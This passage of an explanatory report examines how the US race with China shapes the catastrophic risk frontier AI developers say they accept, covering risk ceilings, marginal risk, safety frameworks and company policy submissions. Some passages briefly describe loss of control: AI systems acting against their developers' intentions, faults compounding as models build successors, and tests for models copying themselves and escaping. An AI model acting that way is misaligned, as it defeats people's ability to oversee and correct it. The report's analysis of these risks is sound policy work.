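# The race with China and the level of catastrophic risk that AI developers say they accept

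## What does it mean for an AI developer to accept a level of risk?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading US-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI since 2026). Several of their leaders have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but have also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in building it. Although the danger is a reason to go slowly, the rivalry is a reason to keep pace and may have made the companies willing to take more risk than they otherwise would. In July 2026 Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Zhao's warning that fear of falling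 behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Catastrophic risk, in this debate, is the chance that AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The popular word "doom" covers several routes to it, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as ranging from bad actors using powerful AI as a weapon to advanced systems escaping human control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this could happen. Today's models occasionally behave in ways nobody intended. If models designed their own successors, these faults could compound with each generation, becoming more frequent and less understood, until people lost control.

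Many people inside the companies share this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

### Estimate, ceiling and rule

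A company accepts some risk if it keeps building something it thinks could kill people on a large scale. Saying how much risk it accepts requires distinguishing between an estimate, a ceiling and a rule, which public debate often confuses. An estimate is a belief about how likely a catastrophe is. A ceiling is the highest chance of catastrophe at which the company would still go ahead. A rule requires the company to add safeguards or stop if a specified event occurs, usually a particular test result. Two people can agree on the estimate and choose very different ceilings, because a ceiling depends on what they hope to gain and how much risk they think they have a right to impose on others.

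*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a ceiling a "risk threshold" and the usual form of rule a "capability threshold". In its example, a ceiling might be that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Ideally, a company derives the rule from the ceiling. After setting the ceiling, it maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm. It then works out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the ceiling, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. The rule requires those safeguards once a model reaches that level of ability.

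In practice, the companies wrote rules for managing risk but mostly did not set a maximum level they would accept. By November 2025 at least 12 of them had published or announced safety frameworks, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. These frameworks set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical example, a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers treat such a model as an intolerable risk unless they add sufficient safeguards. They seldom state how probable an attack would have to be before they considered the risk intolerable.

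Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest was a 2018 Google pledge to proceed with materially risky applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, which the researchers thought very vague. Also in 2024, 16 companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to define those thresholds by model capabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies were still using capabilities as a proxy for risk. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "an acceptable level" of risk, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no risk modelling to show that the company's thresholds keep risk at that level.

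There is a respectable reason for the gap. Estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues themselves advise companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds, and to use ceilings as a help in setting them. But they see a cost in having no ceiling at all. A company with a product to launch will be tempted to conclude that whatever risk it has just estimated is acceptable, and a limit fixed beforehand makes that harder. (It also gives the company a motive to produce a lower estimate.)

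In September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a speaker's probability of catastrophe, and he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) includes no level of risk at which he would stop. Anthropic kept building, but it does not follow that the most risk he would accept is 25% or higher, because he was estimating how AI development as a whole would turn out, including at other companies. Someone who believes that most of the danger will exist with or without Anthropic may instead limit the risk that Anthropic adds.

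### Absolute, marginal and conditional risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of catastrophe, and marginal risk is the difference one developer makes to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a company goes ahead and 24% if it stops. The absolute risk of going ahead is then 25%, and the company's marginal risk is one percentage point. The company would have to stop under a 10% ceiling on absolute risk, but could continue under a two-point ceiling on marginal risk. If a reckless rival raised the two figures to 40% and 39.5%, the company's marginal risk would halve even though the absolute risk had risen by 15 points.

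Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, regard marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence is thin, which makes comparing risks easier than estimating the total. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with what people can do unaided, with models from a past year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had indicated that they take competitors' models into account. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and found that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

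The choice matters because if each developer allows itself one percentage point more risk than the riskiest model on the market, ten releases can add ten points without anyone breaking a limit. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also doubt that matching a careless rival adds as little risk as it seems to, because some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths can do more damage together than either could alone. A developer does need to know what difference its own decision makes, so the blog post *marginal risk is bs* goes too far in calling marginal risk "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". But a developer cannot tell from marginal risk whether the total has become too high.

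Some developers say when they would slow down or support a pause, instead of giving a number for the risk they accept. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so", as quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

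Someone who takes this position would prefer less risk but accepts the current level because of what others are doing. They haven't named a level of risk at which they would stop even if others continued. Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that doing so would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

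The condition is also hard to meet. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and anyone who kept training in secret could take the lead. Until somebody can verify that the others have stopped, a developer gives up little by offering to stop with them. Anthropic has promised research on verification, and progress on it would make the offer more meaningful.

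### What an explicit ceiling looks like

Older industries put numbers on the risk they accept, and a regulator often chooses those numbers. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual company, decides how frequent catastrophic accidents may be. Its limit for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

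The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors that the operator must reduce such a risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, the operator may carry on only after making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and established good practice is enough.

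| Risk | Level | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | above 1 in 1,000 a year | unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Death of a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | above 1 in 10,000 a year | unacceptable |
| Death of a worker or a member of the public | below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | broadly acceptable |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | above 1 in 5,000 a year | intolerable |

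The limit for workers approximates the risk that people were already running in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, according to Risktec, a safety consultancy, and most industries stay far below it. In British construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. HSE based the limit for large accidents on a political judgement about the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living around the plants, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes all its figures as guidelines to apply with common sense.

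Amodei's 25% can't be compared directly with these figures, because it has no time span and because things can go "really, really badly" without everyone dying. But as a rough guide to scale, a 25% chance of everyone dying, spread evenly over a hundred years, would give each person about a 1 in 350 chance of dying from it each year, nearly thirty times HSE's upper limit for the public.

HSE did not think such limits hold for all time. What a society tolerates, it wrote, "may differ in peace or war".

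### How a race could raise the accepted risk

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest with China in which delay endangers national security. In July 2026, Axios reported this view among US developers and policymakers, who feared that slowing down unilaterally would cede the frontier to China. Amodei made a different kind of argument about the contest on the day he gave his 25% estimate. He attacked the Trump administration for letting American companies sell chips to China, which he called "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios, 2025). This is an argument for holding China back, which does not require anyone in America to take less care.

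Race framing could raise the accepted risk in three ways, and each would leave different evidence behind.

The race with China could raise the maximum risk that a leader will accept. A leader who would once have stopped at a 5% chance of catastrophe might decide that losing to China would be so bad that a 10% chance is worth taking. The leader would accept more risk without changing their estimate of it, much as HSE supposed might happen in war. Evidence of this would be a rise in a stated limit, or a leader saying openly that the race justifies more danger.

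The race with China could lead a company to add a competitor clause to its safety framework. The company would keep its triggers and required safeguards, but the clause would let it relax the safeguards because of what rivals do. Readers can look for such a clause by comparing successive versions of the framework. Adding the clause weakens the company's promise immediately, but the danger grows only if the company invokes it. A clause about "other developers" does not by itself show that the company had China in mind, since an American competitor would trigger it just as well.

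Race framing could instead make a company expect worse results from holding back. Its ceiling and rules stay the same, but it comes to believe that if it stops, someone less careful will build the same system. In the invented example above, suppose the company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it stops rises from 24% to 30%, while its estimate if it goes ahead stays at 25%. Going ahead now looks like the cautious choice, even though the company might have refused a 25% risk if it had no rivals. This effect is the hardest to detect, because the company's leaders can sincerely deny that they have become more tolerant of risk. The evidence is in their predictions about what would follow a pause. Whether those predictions justify going ahead depends on how close behind the rival is and whether it would really take less care.

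## What did company leaders say about risk and rivals before 2025?

Whether the race with China has raised the risk companies accept depends on how much they accepted before. The oldest relevant promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which sets out its principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

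The promise in OpenAI's Charter was a rule with the opposite effect of a competitor clause, because it required OpenAI to give way when a rival pulled ahead. But it applied only to rivals with good values and a concern for safety, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter names no country, and someone at OpenAI who expected a Chinese developer to neglect safety could have raced it to the end without breaking the promise.

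In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had left the Charter's promise out of a new set of principles, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. This is a reason to share AGI, and it has little to do with how much risk is acceptable in developing it.

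### Warnings and rivals in 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too. OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential. It counted "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make it change its plans for releasing models, and said AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

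A month later, Anthropic warned in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI systems, with possibly catastrophic results. It described three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic added that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

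Anthropic's statement comes as close to an absolute limit as any from 2023, because the company made no exception for a rival that kept building. But it did not say how probable the pessimistic scenario would have to be before it would stop building. It said its role in that scenario would be to gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act.

Anthropic also had a reason to keep up with its competitors that had nothing to do with China. It believed that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable models, so a safety-minded company that was too cautious would end up studying systems far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and held it back for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In effect, Anthropic was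 applying a test of marginal risk. (In the same essay it announced plans for the kind of commitment that later became its safety framework.)

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild", and independent experts would audit the results. When a senator pressed him on his worst fears, he said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". His opening statement both called for licensing and said that "U.S. leadership is critical" if powerful AI is to reflect democratic values. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

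Altman brought up China as a rival when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with such an agency. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else" made faster progress, and another was burdening small companies with rules that only large ones could afford to follow. He still wanted the agency, and he thought America could lead while helping to set global rules, partly because of its power over the companies that supply the necessary chips. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), his written statement for the hearing, likewise combined a licensing or registration requirement with a commitment to keeping the United States in the lead. Fortune (2025) reported that two years later, at a hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down".

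The senators also asked about a pause. More than 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach. He preferred standards that a model must meet before training. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and would need to stop, but said it had seen no reason to do so yet. He did not mention China in this answer, but Richard Blumenthal, the senator chairing the hearing, objected that America had "adversaries that are moving ahead" and that the world would not wait.

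Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter, answered that keeping pace with foreign rivals requires research, which is different from releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the race to defend speed in both research and product releases. Marcus also thought competition was already making companies less careful, but he meant competition between Microsoft and Google over search engines.

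Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the possibility of existential risk meant the world could not only react to events. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grew each year, an early proposal for pacing. They also proposed that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, oversee the most powerful projects.

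They then said OpenAI was building the technology because they expected enormous benefits and believed it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence from being created. The cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were joining in, so stopping them all would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. They did not mention China, but their argument implied that one company's restraint would achieve little, and naming a hostile rival would have strengthened it.

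On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Meta's leaders had not signed when the statement came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement treats extinction as a danger that all countries share, and its signatories included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does not commit signatories to stop developing AI or to accept any particular limit.

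Amodei (2023) made the fullest argument about rivals that year in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, given to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. He warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He then asked why anyone should develop the technology if the risks were so severe, and gave three reasons. The first was its benefits. The second was that giving it up in the United States would hand its power and risks to "adversaries who do not share our values", though he did not name China in the testimony. The third was that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them.

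Amodei supported regulation despite the threat from adversaries. He wanted the United States to secure its supply of chips, the machines that make them and trained models, to keep all three away from "bad actors". He said this would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. Every new model would have to pass safety tests during training and before release. Amodei accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

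In this argument, a country's lead allows it to be cautious, so a smaller lead allows less caution. Amodei did not say what should happen if the lead disappeared, or how much risk would be too much. He told senators in his spoken statement at the July hearing that he would not have founded Anthropic unless he believed that AI's benefits "could outweigh its risks" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, 2024). By that standard, a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk.

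### The case for winning in 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He was not a company leader, but his essays combined much of what the leaders had said in passing into one argument. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated AI researchers could then produce superintelligence very quickly. He believed that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military and economic advantage. He feared that China would steal the key discoveries from poorly guarded American laboratories and then build data centres and power plants faster than the United States could.

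Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously. He thought reliably controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable problem, and he worried that developers would have to solve it during very rapid progress. His answer, which resembled Amodei's from the year before, was that a country with a comfortable lead could spend some months of it on safety, whereas one that was only just ahead would feel forced to rush. On this view, a larger lead over China reduces the risk of catastrophe, but only if the leader uses the time for safety. Working to enlarge the lead also makes the hazardous systems arrive sooner.

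In July 2024, Altman published a Washington Post op-ed entitled *Who will control the future of AI?* He described one possible future in which the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits widely, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and predicted that if authoritarian states took the lead, they would make companies hand over users' data and would build new tools for surveillance and cyberattack. To prevent this, he wanted better security at AI companies, much more investment in data centres and power, clear rules on exports and new international institutions.

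Altman still wanted international institutions to set norms for safety, and mentioned a body like the IAEA as one possible model. But both of the futures he described assume that somebody will be in control of advanced AI, and his op-ed is about who that will be. In February 2023 OpenAI had named both misaligned AGI and an autocratic regime with a lead in AI as possible causes of grievous harm to the world. Altman's op-ed was about the second danger. This is a considerable change of emphasis, but it does not show that he had become willing to accept a higher chance of losing control, because an op-ed about geopolitics may leave out things its author still believes.

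Amodei set out a strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about what could go right with AI. He thought powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, greatly improve mental health and help poor countries. But he feared that it would also help autocracies with propaganda, surveillance and military power. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up AI quickly and denying adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, its opponents would find it better to join it than to compete with it.

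He opened the essay by saying that he thought and talked a great deal about the risks, and that most people underestimated how bad they could be. But he called for more speed than he had in his July 2023 testimony. In the testimony, he wanted to protect an existing lead so that Congress could impose strict tests, even if they slowed development. In the essay, democracies would gain their advantage partly by scaling quickly, and he did not say how much safety work should precede each step. He supported keeping chips from adversaries both times, and doing so could in principle allow more time for that work.

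In November 2024 Meta allowed US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security to use its Llama models, despite its general ban on military uses. Llama is an open model, which others can download and run themselves. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that American open models should become the world's standard, for economic as well as military reasons, and that China was racing to develop its own. He promised responsible and ethical uses but did not discuss loss of control. That omission is weak evidence that the race had made Meta's leaders less cautious, because they had not signed the extinction warning of 2023 either.

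### What the dates show

Altman was warning about Chinese progress in May 2023, and Amodei was warning about adversaries two months later. Both warnings came well before 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that alarmed many Americans about their lead, so neither event can explain them. The US government was also making a similar argument by 2023. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

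The dates are consistent with R1 and the new administration having changed how the companies used the argument. In 2023, Altman and Amodei each wanted both American leadership and binding rules on their own companies, and Amodei was willing to let those rules slow him down. By the end of 2024 both were putting more weight on winning, though neither had publicly withdrawn his warnings. None of the leaders had stated a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, so there is no earlier number to compare with a later one. They had publicly stated conditions, such as licences, tests before release and OpenAI's promise to step aside. A company that drops or weakens such a condition is allowing itself more risk, even if it never mentions a percentage.

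## How did the companies use the race with China in the 2025 policy debate?

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited the public to help write a national plan for AI. The leading developers could use their responses to repeat, weaken or drop the conditions they had proposed in 2023. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and he ordered the new plan three days later. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

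Those aims encouraged companies to write about winning, but left them free to write about danger. The government listed risks, regulation, safety standards and the assurance of model outputs among the subjects on which it wanted advice. Each submission could run to 15 pages, and the deadline was 15 March. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 replies. (NITRD is the federal office that coordinates research on computing.)

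### DeepSeek, Paris and Google's principles

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. The model did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek charged far less for its use and let anyone download it. A week later, the company's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and NBC 5 reported that this unsettled US markets. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, repeated the phrase in its advice to the White House.

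Amodei responded on 29 January with an essay that readers reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the American frontier in some respects and at lower cost, but thought many claims about the threat to US leadership were greatly overstated. He concluded that export controls on chips to China had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's are normal and that companies spend the savings on training better models, so the supply of chips still determines who can build the most powerful systems. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Unless China could buy that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

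Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding China up because its engineers were learning from scarcity to do more with less computing power. Either way, chip controls are meant to slow China, and a company can support them without taking more risk itself.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles a list of applications it had said since 2018 that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave geopolitical rivalry as part of the reason, writing that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it. The deleted limits covered what people could use Google's AI for and had little to do with whether the company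 could keep control of its models. The list had also contained a pledge to weigh benefits against material risks, which Google kept in the new principles in slightly different words.

A week later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris. Earlier summits in the series, such as the one in Seoul, had been about safety. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), officials had made beating China a major priority and were removing or reshaping Biden's safety policies, so the companies knew what kind of advice the administration would welcome.

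### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's submission came from Lehane (2025), its vice-president for global affairs. He opened with the Chinese Communist Party's determination to overtake America in AI by 2030. He thought DeepSeek's R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but mattered because it showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

Lehane listed four strategic advantages that he believed China had. As an authoritarian state, it could quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. Through its Belt and Road programme, which finances infrastructure abroad, it could press other countries to adopt Chinese AI. The other two advantages he listed came from Western rules that OpenAI wanted to change. The AI laws that American states were considering would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and copyright law restricted the data available to Western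 developers, whereas he expected Chinese developers to ignore it.

To deal with the state laws, Lehane proposed preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states since the start of the year. Under his proposal, the federal government would offer companies a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would test their models, compare them with foreign ones, share classified intelligence about threats and help develop standards against national security risks. Companies that joined would have an easier path to government contracts and would be protected from liability, including under state rules on the security of frontier models. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most of the top developers had already volunteered for such testing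 under Biden. They would therefore have received new legal protection largely in exchange for something they had already promised.

Lehane cited California's SB 1047, which had failed six months earlier, as an example of a state rule to override. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers could also have faced lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom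 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

OpenAI had therefore opposed state safety law well before R1 appeared, and R1 gave it another argument for the same position. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote in *America crafts an AI action plan* that both OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of it.

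The plainest example is the request on copyright, in which OpenAI used the race to avoid a cost. Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people use copyrighted works without permission for certain purposes, and newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over whether it covers training AI models. Lehane told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer found it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. The argument also has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

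Two smaller requests asked the government to do less checking for the sake of speed. Lehane suggested that some AI infrastructure could skip environmental review, for instance through "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership". He also wanted agencies to be able to test AI tools on real data under a temporary waiver from the government's cloud-security approval process, which took 12 to 18 months and, in his view, had no clear evidence that it added protection. The dangers here are pollution and leaked data, which are far from catastrophic. But once delay counts as a national loss, anyone who wants a time-consuming check has to prove that it is worth the delay, and this reasoning would apply equally to safety tests on a frontier model.

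### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2025) submitted its ten-page response a week before OpenAI. It expected that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates in most fields could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and it wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. In support, it cited its own tests of two models. Its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 was less capable, but it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was obviously malicious.

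Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, and to have its parent agency develop national security tests. (In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Anthropic was more tentative about rules for developers. It wrote that companies like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them, but that the government first needed the means to produce and weigh such evidence. This condition is odd because Anthropic presented such evidence about its own model in the next paragraph.

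Anthropic's other requests were more concrete. It wanted the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that the existing export controls didn't cover. It wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked the government to lower the limit on how many advanced chips buyers in many countries could order without review, which was then 1,700. Within the United States, it wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, because it projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then.

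These requests have opposing implications for catastrophic risk. Chip controls could give American developers more time, while 50 gigawatts of power would help them move faster. In 2023 Amodei wanted to secure the chip supply so that America could adopt strict safety standards. In March 2025 Anthropic wanted chip controls to "widen the U.S. AI lead", and it did not suggest using any of that lead to be more cautious.

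In April 2025, Amodei was still arguing publicly that a lead over China could help make AI safer. In an essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, he wrote that democracies with a clear lead might "spend" part of it on putting this research on a firm footing before they built truly powerful AI. His company's advice to the White House a month earlier had not included this argument.

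### One rival, several policies

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) comes closest to openly arguing for tolerating more risk. Google wrote that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It wanted voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks and preemption of state laws on frontier models. It opposed government checkpoints on the development of underlying models, and did not think developers should be responsible for how customers used them. Google was clearly asking for the balance to shift away from caution, though one could think regulators worry too much and still want each company to be as careful as before.

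Google also framed AI as a race, but it mentioned China only twice, both times in a passage on patents. It described "a global AI competition" and an American lead that was "not assured". A search for the word "China" would miss this framing.

Meta was much blunter. In a submission it gave to Platformer, it told the White House that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Meta had made much the same case for open models in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), two months before DeepSeek released R1. It was still making that case in August 2026, when Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions"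 that benefit "foreign labs", according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Open release matters for catastrophic risk because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, even if it later learns that the model is dangerous.

In a late February blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attacked the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that the middle tier could import. Smith argued that the caps would drive countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland to other suppliers, and so become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

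All four companies that commented publicly on the diffusion rule agreed that America must stay ahead, but each wanted a different policy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the middle tier of countries to prevent smuggling. Microsoft wanted the caps removed, OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, and Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Their positions fitted their businesses fairly well. Microsoft was spending $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure around the world, whereas Anthropic rented its computing power and had less to lose from limits on exports. The administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

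### The same two companies in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic had also sent formal comments to another federal agency in June 2023, so their 2025 comments can be compared with earlier documents of the same kind. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, had asked that April how to hold AI developers accountable.

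OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Developers might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To hold a licence, they might have to assess the model's risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. OpenAI also suggested enforcing licences through the companies that supply computing power.

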